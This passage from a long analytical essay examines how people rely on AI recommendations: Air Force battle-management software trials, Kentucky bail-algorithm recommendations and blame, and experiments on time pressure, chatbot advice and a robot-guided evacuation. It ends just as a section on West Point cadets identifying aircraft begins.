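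Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People typically took around 19 minutes, and the software's recommendations were "up to 90% faster".

The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, while the 48% appears to cover the human teams as a whole. If there were seven tools and the other six had each scored 50%, the average would have been 57%, not far above the human teams. The real average may be much higher, but the Air Force hasn't published it. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best team, or the average tool with the average team.

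"Up to 90% faster" is also a maximum, so the typical saving could have been 40% or 85%. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the other times in Henley's account, since going from 19 minutes to under one minute saves about 95%. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, omits both qualifiers and reports 90% and 97% as the results for AI systems in general.

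According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the Air Force itself judged the plans. It hasn't published its criteria or said whether the judges knew which plans came from software. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes the standard as whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the available forces. A plan can meet this minimum standard and still be much worse than another.

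Ohlund admitted to Breaking Defense that the trial was hard on the human teams. Most of them had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The teams had to absorb about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and the organisers deliberately put them under time pressure. The software got the same documents, but the company with the best tool had first reworked all the data and written guidance into a form its program could use. The software's time of under a minute presumably does not include that work.

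The result still has some value despite these handicaps, because staff in a real war would also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and a computer that retains every page of a briefing has a real advantage. A bigger problem is that the DASH 3 simulation didn't fully include weather, and people had to announce closed airfields and delays themselves. Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH 2 involved cloud, so the 97% may be a poor guide to how often the software makes that kind of mistake.

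Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, unlike the Maven targeting system, which American forces already use. According to Breaking Defense, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that a force can carry out.

### Too many plans to read

In DASH 2, the software produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in one hour, or 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent five seconds on each would need 25 minutes to read the solutions to one problem, which is longer than the 16 minutes people needed to write three plans of their own. Reading all 6,000 would take more than eight hours.

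A battle manager with an hour for 20 problems has three minutes per problem, enough to look at 36 of the 300 plans for five seconds each. Five seconds is too short to notice that a weapon's sensor won't work in cloud. At 30 seconds per plan, the battle manager can read six. That is still more than three, so the software could widen the choice even for someone who ignores 98% of its output, depending on which six plans come first.

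Someone or something therefore has to filter the plans. In DASH 2 the software filtered them by ranking its recommendations based on the situation and the commander's intent (a statement of what the commander wants to achieve). *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) proposes a system that compares plans in a simulated war game, using criteria such as the probability of success and expected damage, and recommends the "optimal" one. It would also show the commander the predicted outcome of each plan and the reasons behind it. A commander could check that comparison for five plans, but with 300 would have to accept most of it without checking.

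Ranking also tends to fill the top of the list with similar plans, because a small change to a plan usually changes its score only slightly. The first six plans a battle manager reads may therefore be nearly identical.

### Different ideas or versions of one idea

Ohlund gives the example of a bomber that can attack from several directions, each with its own risks and need for supporting aircraft. With six directions, ten departure times and five combinations of support, software could list 300 plans (6 × 10 × 5), all of them bomber attacks. A staff officer who suggests just three plans, to bomb a radar site, jam it or fly around it, offers a wider range of approaches.

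The 300 versions are still useful. If a refuelling aircraft breaks down, a plan with a different departure time could save the mission. Ohlund argues that having many plans keeps options open as the situation changes. But these versions don't help a commander who should have considered a different approach, such as jamming the radar.

Schubert, Hansen and colleagues (2025) at the Swedish Defence Research Agency faced this problem in *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations*. Their program assigns each of up to 16 platoons to one of 14 areas to stop an enemy advance. With 16 platoons there are 14^16 possible plans, or about two billion billion. The program starts with 256 widely varied plans, simulates the battle for each, and makes new plans by moving a platoon or combining two earlier plans, favouring the better ones. With ten platoons it tests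 about 4,500 plans.

Many of the best plans look alike, as expected when the program builds new plans from old ones. Schubert and colleagues don't want to show the top plan alone, because the commander could then only accept or reject it, with little chance to use their own expertise, and might ignore the system.

Their solution is to group similar plans and display the best one from each group. They calculate the difference between two plans as

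difference = 1 − (1 − d/n) × (1 − v)

where n is the number of platoons, d is how many of them the two plans put in different places, and v is the gap between the plans' results, as a share of the gap between the best and worst results. Take two plans for seven platoons that differ in the position of one platoon, with v = 0.1. The difference is 1 − (6/7 × 0.9), or about 0.23. If the results are equal but five platoons are in different places, it is about 0.71.

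For seven platoons, the program sorted its plans into 51 groups and displayed the ten best. Only two groups contained any plan that stopped the enemy, so the other eight displayed contained only losing plans. A commander might still want to see those, because a plan that narrowly loses in the simulation might win in reality. The simulation ignores terrain and weather, and its enemy platoons always follow the same routes.

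Even 51 probably overstates the number of distinct ideas, because the formula counts results as well as positions. Two plans that differ by one platoon can fall into separate groups if one does much better than the other. Schubert and colleagues leave open how commanders would work with the system.

Plans from language models may have a similar problem. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found that about 49% of the maths problems people wrote required students to compute something, compared with 81% of those that models wrote from a direct prompt. By one measure, the models' feedback on essays was 27 to 50% more alike than people's, and the gap grew to between 48 and 59% once the researchers masked superficial differences. Classroom exercises are very different from air combat, and the Air Force hasn't said which DASH tools used language models. But someone could check the DASH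 plans for the same problem by sorting each tool's 300 solutions by main idea and counting the ideas.

### What the battle managers considered

Some participants said DASH 2 had widened their thinking. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs sensors on something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a system in space might do the job without endangering a plane. He saw the software's purpose as finding options that people wouldn't otherwise have thought of. Similarly, doctors in the sepsis study were more likely to consider diuretics after seeing them on the screen.

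The software may not have prompted these ideas, however. The battle managers told DefenseScoop that having ships, space systems and cyber weapons in the simulation was eye-opening. A crew given a printed list of the same weapons might have had the same ideas.

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool in a larger trial, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH). Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the first tool recommends actions to take against a target and the second ranks the capabilities that could carry out each action. The third works down the ranking, adding the support each pairing of action and capability needs. If the first tool leaves out the best action, the other two have no obvious way to restore it, so even a long final list could lack it.

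Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager in that trial, said that one task used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and with the tool they could do five or six in the same time. His team seems to have used the time it saved to do more tasks rather than to compare more plans for each one. That may be the right decision in a battle, but faster planning doesn't necessarily lead to considering more options.

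In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the analysis of MASH was still under way, but that the approach could greatly expand the number of viable options available to commanders. A commander may weigh only some of them. To measure how many, the Air Force would need to record how many plans each person opened, how different the plans were, and how often the person took the first on the list. Layton and colleagues recorded the routes that each of their 30 pilots explored, so such a record is feasible.

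The published DASH results include none of these figures. The 97% and 48% describe the quality of the plans, but the results don't show how many invalid plans the battle managers accepted, so they provide no direct evidence on automation bias. Some of the data may exist, because Air Force researchers recorded operators' performance and workload during DASH 2. In a report on decision-support systems for commanders, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that military units document users' mistakes as well as flaws in the software. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further trial in July 2026 in which software assessed each run as it happened, but gives no figures for how many plans the crew considered or how many were valid.

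## Bail judges and the cost of departing from a recommendation

A commander could read every plan on a ranked list and still choose the first, because choosing the seventh would be harder to explain if it failed. Bail decisions in Kentucky offer evidence that people may reason this way. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 cases there. Judges had been hearing a computed risk rating for each defendant, and then began to hear a recommendation as well. The recommendation made them 30 to 40% more likely to choose the lenient option in borderline cases, although the way the rating was calculated hadn't changed.

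After an arrest, a judge sets the terms for releasing the defendant before trial. The judge may set money bail, a sum the defendant has to post to leave jail, or take the lenient option and require no money. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky defendant who couldn't pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

### Separating the recommendation from the risk score

Kentucky's algorithm was a checklist of twelve questions. For example, a pending case added seven points and a previous felony conviction added one. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. A court officer described the case to the judge by phone and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

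In June 2011 a new state law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could decline the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

This created a natural experiment, in which a real-world change divides people into groups without a researcher assigning them. The share of lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases, which started at 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases.

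Albright then looked at the boundary between 13 and 14 points, where defendants are very similar but only those with 13 or fewer got the recommendation. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient just below the boundary than just above it. The recommendation doesn't explain the whole gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for defendants below the boundary and "high" for those above it, and defendants just above it more often had a felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

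The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some of them may have been considering it for the first time. Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the labels by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The label made a difference of 7.9 points there before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

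Judges were lenient in about 16% of cases just above the boundary, so an increase of 4.6 to 6.2 points is a relative increase of 30 to 40%. The recommendation changed the decision for about five or six of every hundred borderline defendants. Judges went against the recommendation and set money bail for roughly 70 of the hundred.

The range of 30 to 40% covers uncertainty about who was using the labels, but not sampling error. The data include less than three months before the law, so the earlier gap of 6.5 points is a noisy estimate. However, a separate check supports the finding. People charged with a misdemeanour who had no risk factors were easy to recognise as low risk without a computer, yet lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 points from 66%.

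None of this shows that judges relied too much on the algorithm. The legislature chose the cut-off as a matter of policy, and a cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing. The effect on jails may also have been small. An American Constitution Society brief (2018) found that Kentucky's reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Some of the people who no longer had to post money might have paid it and been released anyway.

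### Cover for a decision that goes wrong

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can show that a person kept in jail would have behaved well, so judges have a reason to be harsh. Under the new law, Albright told McKay, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

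Judges in Kentucky had always known that they could release people without money bail. According to this account, many avoided doing so because of the possible consequences for themselves.

Albright gives some examples of people thinking about blame in this way. New York judges told courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail went on to kill, and a district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. These are anecdotes, but they illustrate the argument that following a recommendation protects officials from blame and departing from one adds to it.

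The Kentucky data fit this explanation but don't prove it. Albright tests it against the theory that recommendations matter only by informing judges' predictions, and argues that judges who already knew the risk level had nothing more to learn. But a judge who sees the label "moderate" still doesn't know how likely the defendant is to offend. Judges could have taken the recommendation as a sign that moderate risk was lower than it sounded, or been persuaded that the state was jailing too many people. Having to give a reason for refusing may also have mattered a little. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright writes more broadly of recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could include more than blame.

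### A model in which errors against the advice cost more

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) formally model the penalty for departing from a recommendation in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. In their model, the recommendation acts as a default, and a judge who departs from it incurs an extra penalty only if the decision turns out to be wrong.

| Mistake | Cost to the public | Cost to the judge if the algorithm said "detain" | Cost to the judge if the algorithm said "release" |
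|---|---|---|---|
| Detaining someone who would have behaved | c₁ | c₁ | c₁ + Δ₁ |
| Releasing someone who offends or misses court | c₂ | c₂ + Δ₂ | c₂ |

The two Δ terms are the personal penalties for being wrong against the advice. Correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant will offend or miss court, a judge told to detain will release the defendant only when

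p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂)

In an invented case, detaining someone needlessly costs 4 and a release that goes wrong costs 6. With no penalty for departing from the recommendation, the judge should release anyone whose risk is 40% or less. The algorithm recommends detention. After watching the defendant answer questions in court and taking the recommendation into account, the judge puts the risk at 30%. Release has an expected cost of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, against 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 for detention, so the judge believes the recommendation is wrong.

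A penalty of 10 for a bad release against the advice raises the judge's expected cost of release to 0.3 × 16 = 4.8. The expected cost of detention is still 2.8, so the judge detains the defendant. Any penalty above about 3.3 would lead to the same decision. With a penalty of 10, the judge will release only people whose risk is 20% or less.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when the penalty for departing from a recommendation is larger, people follow recommendations more and stop acting on what only they know, which makes the results worse for the public. In some settings, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. They suggest letting the algorithm output "don't know" in uncertain cases, so the judge can decide without a default to depart from. They also show that an algorithm should issue recommendations less often if people are afraid to overrule them.

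Kentucky was different because the recommendation was to release. The penalty in the model would then fall on judges who wrongly detained someone, but McLaughlin and Spiess point out that nobody sees this mistake. Albright's explanation fits better. In it, judges already fear blame for a bad release, and the recommendation takes some of that blame away.

In the same example, suppose that, with no recommendation, the judge expects a loss of 16 from a bad release, with 6 for the public and 10 in personal blame. At a risk of 30%, the expected loss from release is 0.3 × 16 = 4.8, more than the 2.8 for detention, so the judge detains the defendant. A law recommending release then cuts the blame to 2. The expected loss from release falls to 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the judge releases the defendant, which is also the better decision for the public. Fear of blame can therefore make a recommendation harmful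 if it pushes people away from a good decision, or useful if it frees them to make one.

### Telling blame from automation bias

A judge who detains someone to avoid blame looks the same from the outside as a judge who trusts the algorithm too much. Both follow a wrong recommendation despite having better information. But if asked privately, the overtrusting judge would estimate a risk close to the algorithm's, while the self-protecting judge might say that the defendant was safe to release.

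An experiment could separate the effect of blame from the effect of the information in the advice by changing only the blame. The experimenter could give two groups the same cases and advice, and tell one group that a panel will investigate any mistake they make by departing from the advice. If that group follows the advice more, the prospect of blame is affecting its decisions. The experimenter should also record what people check and what they believe, since the threat of an investigation may make them study the case harder.

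Judicial elections come close to this test. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. A sudden, brief increase in trust in the algorithm seems an unlikely explanation, but judges may simply get tougher before elections, whatever the algorithm recommends. Evidence that they also followed more recommendations to release would help rule this out.

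Being watched can instead make people follow recommendations less. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, paid 220 people to identify blurred images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion and could switch to it. Everyone had a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus, but half knew that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Those people used the AI 4.5 percentage points less and were 2.7 points less accurate, although they had the same information and financial incentives as the others. Apparently they didn't want to look as though they had relied on the AI, even to a stranger. The review covered their use of the AI rather than their mistakes, which may be why it discouraged them from using it.

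*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) examines tennis umpires' calls after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that can overrule them. On serves, the umpires' average accuracy didn't change, but the mix of mistakes did. Since Hawk-Eye gave them no advice before the call, the likely reason is that being overruled in public made some mistakes more painful than others.

Doctors have some reason to expect more blame for rejecting advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and then harmed a patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) summarize the American experiments as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold a doctor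 liable if the doctor rejected an AI's advice. Because these experiments measure how others assign blame, they don't show whether doctors change their treatment because of it.

People may also accept recommendations to save effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who accepts advice if the AI's chance of being right exceeds their own chance minus the effort of thinking, measured relative to the stakes. Someone who would be right 90% of the time might accept an AI that is right 85% of the time if they consider the effort of working out the answer as bad as losing 10 points of accuracy, even if they neither fear blame nor overrate the AI. Making the task easier should change this person's behaviour much more than changing the blame for departing from the advice.

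Judges should not necessarily be free to overrule algorithms whenever they like. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by making better use of information it lacked. A penalty for departing from the advice would discourage bad overrides by the majority, but also good ones by the few judges who use that information well.

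### What carries over to a chain of command

The same basic incentive probably exists in armies. An officer who rejects the plan that headquarters' software ranked first, and then loses people, will have to explain why, while one who accepted it can point to the ranking. The hundreds of plans from the Air Force's software might therefore not widen the choice much. The officer could open six, privately prefer the fourth and still choose the first. A record of the plans opened would show a thorough search, but the reason it didn't affect the decision would become clear only if the officer chose differently when the expected blame changed.

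The size of the Kentucky effect won't carry over to military decisions, and its direction might not either. In bail decisions, only a mistaken release is visible, but in air defence everyone may see both kinds of mistake, shooting down an airliner and letting a missile through. Which mistake a crew fears more depends on its orders and on what its superiors have punished. The same is true of a soldier approving a recommended strike.

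Judges are also more independent than soldiers, and in Kentucky they could refuse a recommendation with two words. A junior officer may find advice harder to refuse when a superior has endorsed it, because it seems close to an order. But following a recommendation may protect a commander from blame less than it protected Kentucky's judges. The judges could say that the legislature had publicly adopted the policy, while a commander remains legally responsible for an unlawful attack even if software recommended it.

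Armies have the advantage of controlling much of the review process. If investigators examined failures as strictly when officers followed the software as when they went against it, they would remove much of the extra penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. But if they reviewed how often each officer agreed with the software, officers might start rejecting good advice to look independent, as the people in Almog's experiment seem to have done.

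## Decisions under time pressure and in a simulated emergency

Commanders sometimes have only seconds to decide, and checking a recommendation takes longer than accepting it. The evidence is mixed on whether people in a hurry defer more to software. In two recent experiments, people with a time limit followed wrong advice about as often as people without one, although in one experiment those with a limit moved their answers further towards the AI's. In an older experiment, everyone followed a robot during a staged fire, but the study had no comparison group without an emergency, so it cannot show whether the emergency was the reason.

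### Ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Emely Rosbach and six colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the percentage is too low. Direct DNA sequencing, for example, needs at least 25% tumour cells.

The experts first judged 20 images on their own. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each round they had a ten-second countdown for half the images and no time limit for the rest. The AI was a working model, very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the others.

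The researchers counted a case of automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the right side of the 25% threshold but the second was on the wrong side, after the expert saw an AI prediction that was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%. In another 29, a correct prediction led an expert to fix a wrong estimate.

The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the risk when the AI was wrong must have been higher. But some of the 38 cases may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who gives an image 26% one day could easily give it 24% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without AI, so nobody knows how often this happens.

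| Measure | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overturned | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Average error on all images, without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error on all images, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |

The time limit made no difference to how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. But with only 19 cases in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real change of three or four percentage points in either direction.

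When the experts went wrong in this way, they were further off under time pressure. The researchers conclude that hurrying makes automation bias more severe but no more frequent. They didn't test the difference in severity for significance because there were so few cases. A t-test on the published averages and spreads, treating the cases as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.19, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A larger error may also make no difference to the decision. If a sample contains 15% tumour cells, estimates of 35% and 45% would both wrongly send it for sequencing.

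Overall, the AI helped. Experts who had the AI and only ten seconds were closer to the truth than experts who had unlimited time and no AI. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, since the round with AI always came second.

### How far the experts moved towards the AI

The formula for the weight of advice, which runs from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption), is:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

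Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, the AI predicts 40%, and the expert settles on 30%. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. If the expert had dropped to 15% instead, the weight would be −0.25, because they would have moved away from the advice.

The researchers used a regression to estimate how much the experts' final answers depended on their first estimates and on the AI's predictions. Without a time limit, the weights were 0.57 for the expert's estimate and 0.41 for the AI's prediction. With a ten-second limit, they were 0.50 and 0.48, so the AI's prediction counted for almost as much as the expert's own estimate.

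This is a modest change. Ignoring the regression's constant terms, the expert in the example would end up at 0.57 × 20 + 0.41 × 40 = 27.8% without a time limit and 29.2% with one.

The researchers also compared the two conditions using a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

|final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

On this measure, reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.017). But the measure ignores the direction in which experts change their estimates. The expert who drops from 20% to 15% scores 5 / (25 + 5), or 0.17, as if they had partly followed the AI. Rushed estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next, which would raise the score even if the AI had no influence.

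The regression accounts for direction, but it does not easily separate the AI's influence from the effect of the expert's second look at the image. An expert who looks more carefully the second time will tend to move towards an accurate AI prediction even without reading it.

Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is a good way to reduce error, so a weight of about 0.5 isn't necessarily a sign of bias either. Better evidence of bias is that the experts also moved towards predictions that were worse than their own first estimates, although not as far.

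### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They ran three experiments at the Wharton School, with 1,372 people in total, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

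In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles. About two-thirds could open a ChatGPT window next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

People with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half the puzzles. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without access. Those assigned more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident.

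The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because people without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and many people would have come up with the same wrong answer by themselves. The change in accuracy is a better measure. People got 45.8% of the puzzles right without AI, 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

Wrong advice therefore reduced correct answers by 14.3 percentage points, although people opened the chat on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If the chatbot had no effect when it wasn't opened, then consulting it turned a right answer into a wrong one, on balance, about 27 times in 100 (14.3 / 0.528). That is a serious effect, but only about a third as large as the headline figure suggests.

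### Thirty seconds per puzzle

In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the chatbot, and about half of them had 30 seconds for each puzzle. Those with the time limit followed the chatbot's wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for those without it. They also followed its right answers less often, 67.4% of the time compared with 80.3%.

Asking the chatbot a question and reading its reply takes much of the 30 seconds, so the time limit made advice harder to get. In the pathology experiment, the prediction was already on the screen. A deadline may increase reliance more when advice takes no effort to obtain.

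In the pooled data from all three experiments, the time limit lowered accuracy on the puzzles by 13.5 points without AI and by 11.3 points when the AI was wrong. Wrong advice therefore reduced accuracy no more under time pressure than without a time limit.

Gupta (2026) gives a different impression in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, an opinion article in the Stanford Daily, writing that the time limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. Gupta uses this to argue that people approving military strikes may not really be exercising judgment.

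The paper reports an odds ratio of 3.19, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.03 to 9.88. The ratio compares people who followed the AI's wrong answer with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle, so it leaves out those who rejected it and gave a different wrong answer.

The pooled figures imply roughly these shares when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong:

| Outcome | No time pressure | 30 seconds |
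|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong answer | 76% | 80% |
| Rejected it and answered correctly | 18% | 6% |
| Rejected it and still answered wrongly | 6% | 14% |

The odds tripled mainly because fewer people who rejected the AI's answer found the right one. The share who followed the AI rose by only about four percentage points. It is also higher here than in the analysis of the second experiment alone, perhaps because the two analyses treat unfinished answers differently.

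Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* quotes a report that people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time across more than 9,500 trials. But that percentage covers only the trials in which people opened the chat and its answer was wrong, probably about a fifth of the total. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* follows the paper more closely, reporting that reliance "remained strong" under the time limit.

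### Rewards and feedback

The third experiment tested a remedy on 450 people. About half of them earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

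Even so, wrong advice still did a lot of harm, as the share of correct answers shows:

| Group | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18.7 points when people received rewards and feedback, and by 11.7 points when they did not. People who received them tried harder and solved more puzzles on their own, so there were more correct answers that wrong advice could change.

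Shaw and Nave introduced the rewards and the feedback together, so we can't tell which of them helped. Feedback may have mattered more, because it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes. Few people outside a laboratory, though, find out within seconds whether they decided correctly.

### Whichever answer comes first

A deadline could make people defer more to an AI's advice by leaving them less time to check it or look for alternatives. It could also make them stick with whichever answer they had first, the AI's or their own.

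*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier experiments that support this last explanation. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start, and people with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues asked people for their own answer first, and people with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer. In both experiments, people in a hurry stayed closer to whichever answer came first. If this holds generally, a deadline will increase deference when people see the AI's recommendation first and reduce it when they have already decided.

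Mastrianni and colleagues' own experiment shows how strongly people can stick to their first answer. Thirty-five clinicians listened to descriptions of 12 simulated trauma patients and had limited time to decide whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In half the cases, an AI recommendation appeared at the end of the description, when many clinicians had already answered.

In 71 decisions, the clinician was still working on the case when a wrong recommendation appeared. Only two of these changed from right to wrong. But when a correct recommendation appeared, the clinicians kept a wrong answer 51 times and corrected one only 15 times. They all had a time limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have changed their answers more often without one.

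The clinicians' overall odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with a recommendation and a summary of the patient's information as with no AI. The recommendation can't have caused all of this improvement, because even the answers they settled on before the description ended were correct more often with AI (64%) than without it (56%).

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, offer some evidence on searching. They gave 393 people seven documents about a town's polluted water and asked them to write an essay on whether the council should accept the polluter's offer. People had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. The essay score depended mainly on how many valid arguments people made and how they used the documents.

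When people had 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start did better. People who could use it only in the first third of the time averaged 3.80 points, those who had it throughout averaged 3.49, and those without it averaged 2.75. When people had 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start tended to write worse essays. They also remembered less of the documents than people who worked without it.

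The chatbot apparently gave people in a hurry arguments they would have missed, but replaced reading when they had enough time to read. Time pressure can therefore make an AI more useful for widening what people consider. The evidence is indirect, because the essays covered arguments about a single proposal and the researchers didn't count alternative plans.

The evidence on checking is also indirect. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who took longer over a decision relied more on their own judgment, which improved their decisions when the AI was wrong but worsened them when it was right. However, people chose how long to take, so those who were already doubtful may have taken longer.

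### Following a robot during a fire alarm

People facing a countdown on a screen are in no danger when it runs out. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tried to create a more realistic sense of urgency by staging a fire. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how they staged it.

A hidden researcher steered a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" as it led each volunteer to a meeting room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove around in circles. While the volunteer completed a survey with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, although exit signs marked the doorway they had come in by.

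All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it make mistakes minutes earlier. But 13 people are too few to show that almost nobody would refuse to follow such a robot. If one person in five would refuse, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 13 followed it.

It is also debatable whether these people made a mistake, because there was smoke in the hallway they had come through and the robot was pointing to another exit. A robot that takes a wrong route to a meeting room might still point correctly to a fire exit.

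The follow-up tests are more worrying. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Most people didn't leave the way they had come in, and some followed the robot's directions.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. They point out that people in earlier computer simulations, without a realistic emergency, didn't trust a robot that had made mistakes. But those people also saw the robot on a screen, so the emergency wasn't the only difference. To isolate the emergency's effect, the researchers would have needed the same robot to direct people out of the same building when there was no emergency.

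The robot may even have widened people's options. According to Georgia Tech, people in real evacuations sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know. A reliable robot could save lives by pointing out the closer exit. But in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, the summary of a later talk, one of the researchers concludes that people tend to rely on robots when they shouldn't (Wagner, 2024).

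The volunteers in the simulated emergency had one decision to make and were responsible only for themselves. An officer may have been awake for twenty hours and be responsible for other people's lives. Tiredness would probably make the officer check recommendations less, but responsibility could make the officer check them more or less. In *Raising the Stakes*, people facing higher stakes tended to defer more to wrong advice, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

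Deadlines also work differently outside the laboratory. The pathology researchers note that time pressure in their field usually comes from the number of cases waiting. A pathologist with forty samples can spend five minutes on a difficult one and hurry the rest, and an officer reviewing several targets may be able to do the same. A fixed countdown, like the one in Kahn and colleagues' aircraft-identification task, doesn't allow this, so it can't show whether people save their time for the recommendations that most need checking.

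## Identifying aircraft with AI advice: nine countries and West Point

Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, were less than half as likely as civilians of the same age to follow an AI's wrong advice about whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In their 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the cadets a timed task that two of the team had already given to 9,000 adults in nine countries. The researchers think military education may be part of the reason for the difference. But the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways, and were much better at recognising the aircraft.

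### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

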